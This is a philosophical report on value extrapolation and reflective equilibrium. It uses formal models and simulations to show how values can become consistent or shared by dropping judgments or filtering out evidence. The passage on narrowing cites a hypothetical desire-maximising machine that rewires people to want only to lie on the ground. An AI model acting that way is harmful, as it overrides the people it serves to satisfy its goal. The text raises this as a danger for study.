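# When reflection on values becomes consistent by leaving things out

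## What value extrapolation is, and why agreement counts in its favour

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person or group would value after learning more and reflecting better. Philosophers have used the idea since at least the 1970s to explain what is good for someone, or what someone has reason to do. In the 2000s some writers on artificial intelligence took it up as a possible goal for very powerful machines. Both uses start from the idea that present wants are a poor guide, because ignorance, haste and accident have shaped them. *On the limits of idealized values* summarises the general view as the claim that a thing is valuable, relative to a person, if and because that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation, such as getting all the relevant information.

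A reflection procedure is any specified process that turns present values and considerations into reflected values. It might be one person thinking at a desk, a seminar that runs for years, or a computer simulation of either. Its inputs are whatever it starts from or takes in along the way, such as judgments, arguments, evidence, and other people's views.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him, and Fred will predictably wish he had chosen otherwise. He wanted the diamond, and had he known where it was, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition, as opposed to his decision. Getting from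 the decision to the volition here means correcting one belief and changing nothing else about Fred.

Few cases are that simple. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code this Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. Fred would need years of education. He would meet moral questions he cannot yet ask and reject many beliefs of his home islands, and different possible future Freds would probably write different code. Today's Fred might not recognise any of these future Freds. So anyone who wants to extrapolate that far needs a theory of which changes to Fred count as improvements.

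### Three families of proposal

According to ideal-adviser theories, what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of that person would recommend. In "Moral Realism" (1986), reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), Railton imagines an ordinary person, A, and a counterpart, A+, who has full factual knowledge of himself and his situation and reasons without error. A+ considers what he would want A to want, given A's actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) sets a stricter standard, requiring each ideal self to have a maximally coherent and unified set of desires and all ideal selves to end up with the same desires. In *Ethics and the A Priori* (2004), Smith argues that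 without this agreement, facts about what ideal selves want would be too arbitrary to justify anything. Railton expects consensus only to the extent that people and their situations are alike.

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting their principles and judgments to each other until they fit. Nelson Goodman described the method for logic. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, he explains that we amend a rule when it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the method to morality in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, his version starts from a person's considered judgments, which are those they make when reasonably well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain from the answer.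 In the narrow version, the person finds principles that match these judgments and changes little. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, the person also weighs a broad range of rival principles and the arguments for them, and any judgment may be revised.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want after idealised growth, where those wants agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave those alone. Agreement therefore matters more in CEV than in the other two families, because the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wants agree.

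Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, treat all three as closely related. They list several advantages of using value extrapolation as a source of machine goals, including that it may dissolve the contradictions within each person's preferences and may bring different people's values closer together.

### Consistency, coherence and convergence

A set of judgments is consistent if it contains no contradiction. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* rightly calls consistency "a weak requirement". Even unrelated judgments can meet it, such as that lying is wrong and that forests deserve protection. A set is coherent to the degree that its judgments support one another. The judgments that lying is wrong and that advertisers should not mislead children cohere, because the first helps to explain the second.

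Values converge when different people, or different runs of a procedure, end up with the same ones. What Yudkowsky calls "coherence" in CEV is agreement between people, so it is a kind of convergence. Convergence is independent of consistency, since a perfectly consistent person can agree with nobody and a crowd can agree on a contradiction. It also comes in degrees. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out that two people who both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud agree on much more than two people who both want to hear music. If wants are described vaguely enough, there will nearly always be some agreement.

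The first reason to want consistency is practical. Arbital's example is a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Whichever slice they take, they would rather have another. Similarly, if one moral judgment requires an act and another forbids it, no course of action satisfies both. The second reason is logical. Contradictory judgments cannot all be true, so a contradiction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one.

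Coherence seems to offer more support for our values, because a judgment that many other judgments support is less likely to be a quirk of mood or upbringing. Smith argues in "Internal Reasons", as quoted in a review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, that if adding a general desire to our specific ones makes the whole set more coherent and unified, we may properly think the new set rationally preferable. The usual objection, which goes back to Richard Brandt, is that a coherent set of beliefs may still be fiction, since nobody has shown that the judgments it started from were credible. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that the finished set has been tested against all the relevant principles and arguments, which must count for something. That is a fair reply, but its strength depends on how thorough the testing was. If some of the arguments were left out, the set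 can be just as coherent, but the reply no longer applies.

Convergence seems to offer an outside check. Suppose ten people answer a question that has five possible answers. If each picks at random, the chance that all ten pick the same one is (1/5)⁹, about one in two million. So when people who reasoned separately agree, a common source is a better explanation than coincidence. Smith and other moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral facts, think those facts are the common source. Their argument, which Hassan lays out in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, draws on an analogy with science, where physicists disagree, then gradually agree, and the best explanation is that there was a truth to find.

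The arithmetic changes if nine of the ten copied the tenth. Their agreement is then certain, but it is no stronger as evidence than one person's opinion. Hassan lists ways people come to agree without good reasons, including persuasion by gifted speakers, fear of standing out, and political pressure on dissenters. In a 1936 experiment by M. A. Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that only appeared to move. Their reports of the movement differed widely at first, but converged when they had to give them in front of the group. This agreement had a common source too, but that source was the group's influence on its members.

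Smith had argued that ideal reasoners would converge, so he needed to explain why some able people might still disagree. In 1994 he answered that they were guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that this answer failed, because he could not say what either fault consists in without presupposing which conclusions ideal reasoners reach. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them that satisfy him, and arrives at equilibrium, one as a utilitarian and the other as a contractualist. Neither man's equilibrium shows which of them, if either, went wrong. Declaring that one of them had not reasoned properly would restore agreement, but Sobel had noted in 1999 that convergence follows by definition if only those who reach approved conclusions count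 as having deliberated properly.

Not everyone in these debates thinks agreement is necessary. Sobel finds it coherent to think that a person's optional projects give reasons only to that person, and T. M. Scanlon allows that two conflicting equilibria may be equally justified. But when people offer consistency or agreement as a sign that reflection went well, it matters how reflection produced it.

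### Three ways to remove a contradiction

Take a woman, Ines, who holds three judgments:

- She ought to help her neighbour move house on Saturday, because she promised.
- She ought to sit with her sister in hospital on Saturday, because her sister is having an operation.
- Nobody can have a duty to do two things that cannot both be done.

Any two of these can stand together. All three cannot, since Ines cannot be in both places.

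She might correct a mistake, as in the case of Fred and the boxes. She rings the hospital and learns that the operation is a week later than she thought. She drops the hospital judgment, because the reason for it was false, and helps her neighbour with a clear conscience.

She might distinguish a promise to carry furniture from a promise to come whatever happens. Her promise binds her unless something serious comes up, and her neighbour would say the same. She can keep all three judgments by stating the promise more exactly, and she goes to the hospital.

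Or she might drop one side of the conflict. She stops answering her sister's calls and keeps busy, and by Saturday she no longer feels that she ought to be at the hospital, though nothing has shown that judgment to be mistaken.

Ines holds the same two consistent judgments after the phone call as after the unanswered calls, so someone who saw only those judgments could not tell which had happened. The distinction leaves her with three judgments, but they don't reveal how she reached them either, because a fourth might once have clashed with them and disappeared.

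The problem is worse because Ines can always delete a judgment, whereas she can correct a mistake only if there is one, and draw a useful distinction only if one exists. Taking a judgment out of a set never creates a contradiction, and any contradictory set becomes consistent if enough is taken out, so a procedure that aims only at consistency can always succeed by deleting. A procedure that aims only at agreement between people can likewise succeed by leaving out dissenters. If 60 people in a group of 100 share a view and 20 of the 40 dissenters go, agreement rises from 60 to 75 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. Coherence is a little harder to get this way, because a deleted judgment may have been supporting others. Even so, Catherine Elgin warned that the mutual support among a person's commitments "may derive from a judicious disregard for contravening considerations" (quoted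 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry).

In this report, narrowing means a gain in consistency or agreement that comes from removing inputs instead of answering them. Answering an input means showing that it rests on a mistake, or finding a form of it that is compatible with the other judgments. Muehlhauser and Helm describe what amounts to the limiting case, though they raise it as a danger of machines that maximise the satisfaction of desires. People's desires conflict, both within one person and between people, and the easiest way for such a machine to satisfy them might be to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground. Everyone's desires would then be consistent and unanimous without anyone having learned anything.

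Still, leaving something out is often right. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and if he felt less of it he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky leaves the decision to kill out of Fred's volition, and it is hard to object because the grounds for doing so are Fred's own.

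The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case to compare with Fred's. Rawls allowed people to discard judgments in which they have little confidence. Someone with far-right commitments might still feel some pull from equality and liberty, but hesitantly and without a clear idea of what they involve. Rawls's rule would remove those hesitant judgments before reflection could find principles to support them. This person and Fred both end up with fewer conflicts, but Fred dropped something that faced an objection he himself accepts, while this person dropped judgments that faced no objection. To see this difference, one has to look at how the values changed as well as where they ended.

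## How dropping judgments makes one person's values consistent

Ines could have removed her contradiction by dropping any one of her three judgments, and not only the one about the hospital.

The same holds for any number of judgments. If n judgments clash only when someone holds all of them, dropping any one makes the rest consistent. There are n ways to do this, and the results are equally consistent, so consistency gives no reason to choose one over another.

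The choice of which judgments to drop matters more as the number of clashes grows. Suppose two people hold the same thirty judgments, which form ten separate clashes of three judgments each. Dropping any one of the three resolves a clash, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to become consistent by dropping ten judgments. If the two people choose differently in every clash, each keeps twenty judgments, but they share only ten.

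A reflection procedure therefore needs a further rule for deciding which judgments to drop. In reflective equilibrium, the rule is roughly to keep the judgments that fit a good theory. This sounds sensible, but a rule stated only in words is too vague to show how much a person would lose by following it.

### A model of reflective equilibrium

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) presents a computer model of reflective equilibrium. The model represents the narrow version of the method, in which a person adjusts only her judgments and principles.

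The model starts with a sentence pool, which is a fixed list of sentences about some topic together with their negations. A fixed set of valid arguments determines which sentences imply which others. The agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, called principles, and is meant to account for her commitments.

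Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example. An agent starts with three judgments:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five.

These judgments are consistent. The pool also contains a general principle, that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the judgments about the judge and the push, and contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. With the settings Freivogel chose, the agent adopts the principle and reverses that third judgment. She does so because a single principle can then account for everything she believes, even though she had no contradiction to remove.

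Beisbart and colleagues decide between such outcomes by scoring each combination of commitments and theory on three measures. N is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one.

- Account = 1 − (a/N)². Here a is the number of commitments that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the agent has no view.
- Systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves. An empty theory scores 0.
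- Faithfulness = 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = αA·account + αS·systematicity + αF·faithfulness

The weights αA, αS and αF are at least zero and add up to 1. Because the penalties are squared, small losses are penalized only lightly. In a pool of seven, the first initial commitment an agent drops lowers faithfulness by 1/49, and the second lowers it by a further 3/49.

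The agent begins with her initial commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest Z with them. Holding that theory fixed, she then chooses the commitments that give the highest Z. She alternates between these steps until neither changes anything, and Beisbart and colleagues call this stopping point a fixed point. Faithfulness always compares her current commitments with her initial ones, not with those from the previous step.

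She always stops eventually. The pool is finite, so there are only finitely many combinations of commitments and theory. She keeps her current choice if it ties for best, so every change she makes raises Z. This means she can never return to a combination she has left, and eventually she runs out of better ones.

Anyone who follows the rules will reach a fixed point from any starting point, so reaching one doesn't show that they reflected well. The fixed point may not be the best state available either, because each step improves only half of the combination. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random starting points and found that 95 per cent of the fixed points had the highest possible Z. Of these, 75 per cent were what they call full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

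A fixed point may not be consistent either. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants on pools of 12 to 18 sentences. In the original model, only 46 per cent of the fixed points reached from contradictory commitments were consistent (chapter *Consistency*). The share was higher when faithfulness had a low weight. In the variants with penalties that were not squared, contradictions always disappeared if account had more weight than faithfulness, and never did if it had less. So whether the agent gets rid of a contradiction depends largely on how heavily the model penalizes her for abandoning her initial commitments.

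### How an isolated judgment disappears

Beisbart and colleagues work through four cases with a pool of seven sentences, s1 to s7, and their negations. The sentence s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and not-s6, and s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and not-s4. In their case B, the agent starts with s2, s3, s4 and s5, which are inconsistent because s2 implies not-s4. Dropping either s2 or s4 would make the set consistent. The best final state keeps s4, because s1 accounts for it along with s3 and s5, whereas no simple theory accounts for s2 and the rest. When dropping either of two judgments would restore consistency, the model therefore keeps the one that a simple theory can account for together with more of the other judgments.

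Their case D is more troubling. The agent starts with the consistent judgments s3, s4, s5, not-s6 and s7. The principle s1 accounts for the first four but neither implies nor contradicts s7. The only other sentence in the pool that implies s7 is s2, which contradicts two of her other judgments. Suppose, for example, that the first four judgments are about keeping agreements and s7 is the judgment that it is wrong to torment animals. A principle about agreements accounts for the first four but has no bearing on animals.

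The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. In the best final state, the agent's theory is s1 alone and her commitments are exactly what it implies: s1, not-s2, s3, s4, s5 and not-s6. She used to accept s7, but now she neither accepts nor rejects it.

She could instead have kept s7 as a judgment that her theory does not explain, or made it a second principle. The published formulas give the three options the following scores.

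| What happens to s7 | Measure that suffers | Cost | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drops it | Faithfulness | αF/49 | 0.998 |
| She keeps it unexplained | Account | αA/49 | 0.993 |
| She adds it as a principle | Systematicity | αS/49 | 0.989 |

Each option loses 1/49 on one measure and nothing on the other two, so which one is best depends only on the weights. Dropping s7 is the best of the three exactly when faithfulness has the lowest weight. This too is calculated from the published formulas; Beisbart and colleagues do not state it.

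By the same calculation, the agent passes through all three options in turn. Her first theory consists of s1 and s7, and she accepts everything it implies. She then finds that a theory with only one principle scores higher, so she removes s7 from the theory but keeps it as an unexplained judgment. Finally, she drops s7 altogether because her remaining commitments fit the theory better without it. Each step raises Z, but she never finds anything wrong with s7. This is narrowing as defined earlier, because her views fit together better and she dropped the judgment that stood in the way without answering it.

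The steps do not always lead to the option with the highest score. If account has a weight of 0.55 and systematicity 0.35, as in Freivogel's study, the agent stops while s7 is still a principle, although she would score higher without it. She keeps it because removing it from the theory would at first lower Z, and she never takes a step that lowers Z.

Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that the model gives every commitment the same weight, so s7 could be the thing the agent is most certain of. This weakens the defence that a judgment with no links to anything else has less support and is therefore the right one to lose. They add that individual weights would be easy to include. The simplest way is to multiply the penalties for losing s7 or failing to explain it. If s7 counted two and a half times as much as the others, the best of the three options would be to keep it as a principle. A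 strong conviction could therefore survive, but a weaker one would still disappear without anyone examining it.

### What happens without faithfulness

Faithfulness is the only measure that refers to the agent's starting judgments. If αF is zero, the published formula for Z no longer depends on those judgments, so the states with the highest Z are the same for everyone.

In the pool of seven sentences, exactly fourteen states have a perfect score of 1 if the other two weights are above zero. In each, the agent takes one sentence or negation as her only principle and accepts exactly what it implies. One of these states consists of not-s5 and its implications, not-s1 and not-s2. If the agent in case D moved to that state, she would give up all five of her original judgments and have a perfect equilibrium.

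The fourteen-way tie is partly due to a known flaw in the systematicity measure. As Freivogel and Cacean's *Summary* points out, the measure does not distinguish single-principle theories that imply a lot from those that imply very little. A better measure would change which states score highest, but those states would still not depend on the agent's starting judgments. Her starting judgments would still influence which state she reaches, because she chooses her first theory to fit them.

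Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, make a similar point without formulas. If there were no limit on revision, a person could reach equilibrium by picking any theory and changing all her judgments to match. They call this absurd, since she might have changed the subject. For example, someone who denies that promises have any moral force hardly has a theory of promises.

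### Whether separate people end up agreeing

If one person's equilibrium depends on what she started with and what she dropped, different people may reach different ones. Freivogel used the model to measure how often they would reach the same one. Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and, for each set, two random collections of initial commitments, as if two people were reflecting separately on the same topic. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Freivogel analysed only the runs that ended in full equilibrium.

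The same starting point did not always lead to the same result, because the program picks at random when two choices tie for best and neither is the current one. In Case C of the paper by Beisbart and colleagues, the agent starts with s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7, and theories built around s1 and s2 do equally well. Depending on a random choice, she ends up either accepting s4 and rejecting s6, or the other way round. In Freivogel's study, 13,621 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of those led to only one.

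Two people agreed completely much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had a single full equilibrium, 648 (27 per cent) had the same one.

Freivogel also looked for weaker kinds of agreement. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end, although 17 per cent of the pairs that began compatible did not stay so. On average, the two people's commitments also became somewhat more similar.

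Some of this increase in compatible pairs came from people sorting out their own views rather than moving towards each other, because a pair counts as incompatible if either person's own commitments are contradictory. Two people also become compatible if one of them drops a judgment that the other rejects. Freivogel notes that compatible pairs differ only on judgments where one person has a view and the other has none. The counts do not separate agreement reached by dropping a disputed judgment from agreement reached by adopting a shared one.

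Freivogel ran a second set of simulations to address the objection that reflective equilibrium could justify anything. For each of 30 random sets of arguments, he tried all 2,186 starting points, meaning every non-empty set of commitments that didn't include both a sentence and its negation. In a typical case, 870 of these reached full equilibrium, but they ended in only 22 different states. Even so, in all 30 cases, every sentence in the pool was accepted in at least one final state and rejected in at least one other.

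Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights. The table shows the results in order of the weight on systematicity.

| Weights: account, systematicity, faithfulness | Pairs with the same result | Compatible pairs, start → end | Typical number of final states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% | 32 |
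| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% → 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 55 |

The top row uses the weights from case D, at which the agent lost s7. These weights also produced the most agreement. Freivogel's explanation is that systematicity limits the number of theories worth adopting, so there are fewer possible outcomes. The table fits this explanation well. The third and fourth rows give systematicity the same weight, and comparing them suggests that lowering the weight on faithfulness alone makes less difference.

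The agents in these simulations move closer together because each separately fits her judgments to one of a small number of simple theories. They never meet, hear an argument or come across a new fact. Some of their agreement may still reflect learning, since a person who works out what her principle implies finds out something about her own views. But if real people came to agree in this way, their agreement would be evidence that simple theories are scarce, and only weak evidence that the theory they settled on is correct.

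In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which agents consider cases one at a time, much as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each case is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 cases. An agent's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features by which another case can differ and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them.

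When an intuition clashes with her principle, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or put the case aside for later. If she puts the case aside, she no longer has the intuition when she comes back to it, and she sorts the case by her principle. The same happens if she tries to change her principle but cannot do so without reversing an earlier decision.

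These rules ensure that every agent reaches equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose them for that purpose, because they wanted to give the method its best chance and see whether a community would then agree. But each agent succeeds partly by deleting whatever it can't accommodate, so an agent with an intuition that fits no available principle loses that intuition.

The communities did much worse than the individuals. Each community had ten agents, who reflected without influencing one another. When they started from different principles, they usually reached close to ten different equilibria. Starting from the same principle helped a good deal. The best results came when the agents also had the same habits for handling clashes, ranking of features, proportion of cases with intuitions and order of cases. Under those conditions, agents who mostly stuck to one way of handling clashes often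 reached only a few equilibria. Even then they did not always agree, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would have so much in common.

In all of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's results, agents with more intuitions diverged more, because each intuition can create a clash that two agents resolve differently. They also tried making the intuitions systematic, so that agents had an intuition to accept a case only if it had a certain feature. This reduced divergence when few cases came with intuitions, but made no visible difference once more than about a tenth of them did. They note that giving the agents fewer intuitions would produce more agreement, but they rightly call this "uncompelling". A community with fewer intuitions would agree more because its members had less to reconcile.

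The two studies' findings are compatible because they measure different things. Freivogel asks whether people end up closer together than they began, and they usually do. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count the different equilibria that remain, and usually find many. Freivogel's agents also survey the whole pool at every step and can revise anything, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents never reopen a case they have decided. Neither study gives any reason to expect that people who reflect carefully on their own will arrive at the same values.

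### Too conservative, or too ready to discard?

Most critics of reflective equilibrium have worried that people who use it will keep too many of their existing judgments. Richard Brandt, quoted by Beisbart and Brun, complained that it is no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". On this view, people need to revise their judgments only as far as coherence requires, so someone whose prejudices fit together can keep them. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave the example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a win is due after a run of losses. Someone with that belief might find a principle that matches it, and would then count as justified.

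Beisbart and Brun reply that the method can correct people more than this suggests. In wide reflective equilibrium, a person's views must also fit her background theories, so anyone with good reason to accept probability theory has good reason to give up the gambler's fallacy. She also needs a theory that is simple and covers a lot, which may require changing even judgments that are already coherent. She has to respect her initial judgments only enough to avoid changing the subject, and need not keep as many of them as possible.

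According to Beisbart and colleagues, whether the method is too conservative depends on the weights, since more weight on faithfulness makes it more conservative. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested this by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures in 11,250 simulation set-ups. One procedure finds a minimal set of principles behind the initial commitments and then accepts exactly what those principles imply. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent, and otherwise gives up one at random. Freivogel compared how far each procedure moved from its starting point, how often it left contradictions, and how simple its principles were. The model did significantly better than these procedures with some weights and worse with others. When it did well, account and systematicity generally had a lot of weight.

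That is a good answer to Brandt, but putting a lot of weight on account and systematicity leaves little for faithfulness, and when faithfulness has the lowest weight, dropping s7 scores better than keeping it. In the study, moving further from one's starting point also counts as a success. This makes sense if the starting point was a prejudice, but it is a loss if the starting point was a sound judgment that happened to have no connection with the rest.

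The model cannot distinguish these cases because it represents only what a judgment implies and what implies it. Suppose again that s7 is the judgment that tormenting animals is wrong, and that for a second person s7 is an inherited dislike of some group of people. If everything else is the same, both people will drop s7 or both will keep it. A higher weight on faithfulness keeps the prejudice as well as the insight, and a lower weight removes both. So at the same setting the method can be too conservative about one judgment and too ready to discard another, and adjusting the weights will not fix both faults.

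To treat the two people differently, the procedure would need information about s7 itself. Beisbart and Brun suggest that theories about memory, perception or intuition could help provide it, by helping to decide which judgments have some credibility to begin with. They hold that coherence can strengthen that credibility but cannot create it. If the second person learned that her dislike came from a childhood spent hearing lies about the group, she would have a reason to distrust the judgment itself, and would not be dropping it merely to make her values consistent.

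The first person might need a better principle. She had only seven sentences, and the model does not allow her to think of an eighth. Suppose someone adds a sentence, s8, that implies both s1 and s7, perhaps a principle about not taking advantage of those in one's power. By the published formulas, she can now take s8 as her only principle, keep all five of her original judgments, and get a perfect score of 1 whatever the weights. s7 had seemed not to fit only because nobody had yet thought of the principle that would explain it.

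## Rejecting new considerations because they do not fit

The agent who gave up s7 had already held it, but people can also keep their views coherent by rejecting new considerations when they first meet them. Someone who uses a coherence filter accepts new evidence only if it would leave her view at least as coherent as before. This can seem sensible, since a claim that clashes with everything else we know is often mistaken.

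Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, give two cases in which physicists seem to have reasoned this way. In one, the OPERA team reported in 2011 that neutrinos had travelled from CERN to the Gran Sasso Laboratory in Italy faster than light. The statistical evidence was well above the usual threshold for a discovery, but the result contradicted relativity, and many physicists suspected a mistake before anyone had found one. A fibre-optic cable turned out to have a faulty connection, and the corrected measurements agreed with relativity.

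In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value for the electron's charge, based on experiments with oil drops. His value was slightly off because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters often got better values, but physicists played these down or treated them as outliers, and took decades to settle on the right one.

In both cases, a measurement conflicted with a trusted view. The physicists who doubted the neutrino result had it investigated, and the investigation traced it to a faulty cable. The treatment of the electron's charge was narrowing because, on Trpin and Justin's account, the better values lost influence although nobody had identified an error in them.

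### Why a coherent story can be false

To study such a filter, one needs a way to measure coherence. Tomoji Shogenji proposed a simple one in 1999. It compares how likely several claims are to be true together with how likely that would be if they had nothing to do with each other:

Coherence = P(all the claims are true) ÷ (P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × …)

A score of 1 means the claims are independent. A higher score means they tend to be true together, and a lower score means they tend to exclude each other. Suppose 30 of 100 restaurants are crowded, 40 are noisy and 27 are both. For a restaurant picked at random, the claims "it is crowded" and "it is noisy" score 0.27 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4) = 2.25.

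Now suppose that one restaurant in a thousand is on fire, and that those restaurants, and no others, have a fire engine outside. The claims "it is on fire" and "there is a fire engine outside" score 0.001 ÷ (0.001 × 0.001) = 1,000. They are far more coherent than the claims about crowds and noise, but far less likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Erik Olsson (2005) argued that, on any measure of coherence, the more coherent of two sets of claims is not always the more probable, even when other things are equal.

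Olsson still thought incoherence matters. Justin and Trpin, in *Coherentist Echo Chambers*, quote his remark that signs of it are "often a good reason for contemplating a revision". But this leaves open what to revise, and someone with a coherence filter always keeps her old view and rejects the new consideration.

### What the filter does to a learner

Trpin and Justin tested the filter in a simulated world with four yes-or-no facts: whether it is cloudy, whether it is raining, whether the sprinkler is on, and whether the grass is wet. Clouds affect the chances of rain and of someone using the sprinkler, and rain and the sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet. The agents know what affects what, but not how strongly, and their starting estimates are wrong by varying amounts.

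In each round, an agent observes 100 samples of this world and works out new estimates that fit the data. An agent without the filter adopts them. An agent with the filter first finds the most probable state of the world under the new estimates. If that state is less coherent than the most probable state under the old estimates, the agent rejects the whole batch.

This can go wrong with the published probabilities. The most probable state is cloudy and raining, with the sprinkler off and the grass wet. Its probability is 0.324, and the four facts separately have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.647, so its Shogenji score is 2.86.

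Suppose the true chance of rain when it is cloudy is 0.8, and an agent's only mistake is to think it is 0.7. The same state is still the most probable one, but its coherence score is now 2.97, because the agent thinks rain is rarer and so gives more weight to its occurring together with clouds and wet grass. Data that would correct the agent's estimate to 0.8 would lower the score, so the agent would reject them. An agent that starts at 0.9 has a score of 2.75, so the same correction would raise its score and the agent would accept it.

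Trpin and Justin do not discuss this example, but it follows from their network and Shogenji's formula. They also used a measure that divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. With that measure, only the agent at 0.7 learns, whereas with Shogenji's formula only the agent at 0.9 does. The choice of measure may therefore determine which mistakes an agent can correct, even though it has nothing to do with the weather.

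Trpin and Justin give their agents two kinds of bad evidence. With random noise, between 5 and 30 per cent of the observed values flip from true to false or the other way round. With systematic bias, the agents have a 5 to 30 per cent chance of drawing observations from a false version of the world. They imagine, for example, a sprinkler factory that wants to play down how often rain makes grass wet.

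They ran each setting 30 times for 50 rounds, then measured how far each agent's probabilities were from the true ones using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly. The table shows the final distance for agents without the filter minus the distance for agents with it, so a positive number means the filter helped. The columns show how far each starting estimate could be from the truth.

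| Bad evidence | Up to 0.05 | Up to 0.20 | Up to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% random noise | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 15% random noise | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 5% random noise | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| 30% chance of biased data | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| 5% chance of biased data | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

The filter helped most when the evidence was very noisy and the agents started close to the truth. It did harm when the evidence was mostly reliable and the starting beliefs were poor. It almost never helped when the evidence was biased.

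The pattern was similar with all three coherence measures, with fewer observations per round, and in a larger network of eight facts. With 5 per cent noise and the worst starting beliefs, the filter's disadvantage was 0.08 after 50 rounds and still 0.05 after 500.

The successes do not show that checking for coherence is a good way to pick out bad evidence. An agent that starts near the truth and then receives very noisy data will do well if it ignores most of the data, whatever its reason for doing so. Trpin and Justin themselves attribute the benefit to the filter's conservatism. They did not include an agent that rejects batches at random, and such an agent might have done as well.

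The results suggest that checking for coherence can be a poor way to detect biased evidence. Trpin and Justin designed the false version of the world so that its most probable state was less coherent than the true one, which should have made the bias easier to detect. Yet in one of their examples, where the starting beliefs were poor, the agent without the filter moved closer to the truth while the agent with it moved further away. They conclude that the filter occasionally lets in misleading evidence and keeps out reliable evidence.

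Rejected evidence also never accumulates. Rejecting a batch leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, so the fiftieth batch pointing the same way must pass the same test as the first. Something similar may have happened with measurements of the electron's charge, since any one of them can look like an outlier on its own.

One objection to the filter is that it violates Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Trpin and Justin reply that the agent does not know which observations are genuine, so the filter can be seen as a way of deciding what counts as evidence. This is a reasonable defence of being suspicious of a surprising observation, but a weaker defence of discarding it. These agents can only discard it because they have no way to investigate it, for example by checking the cable.

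### Echo chambers that nobody planned

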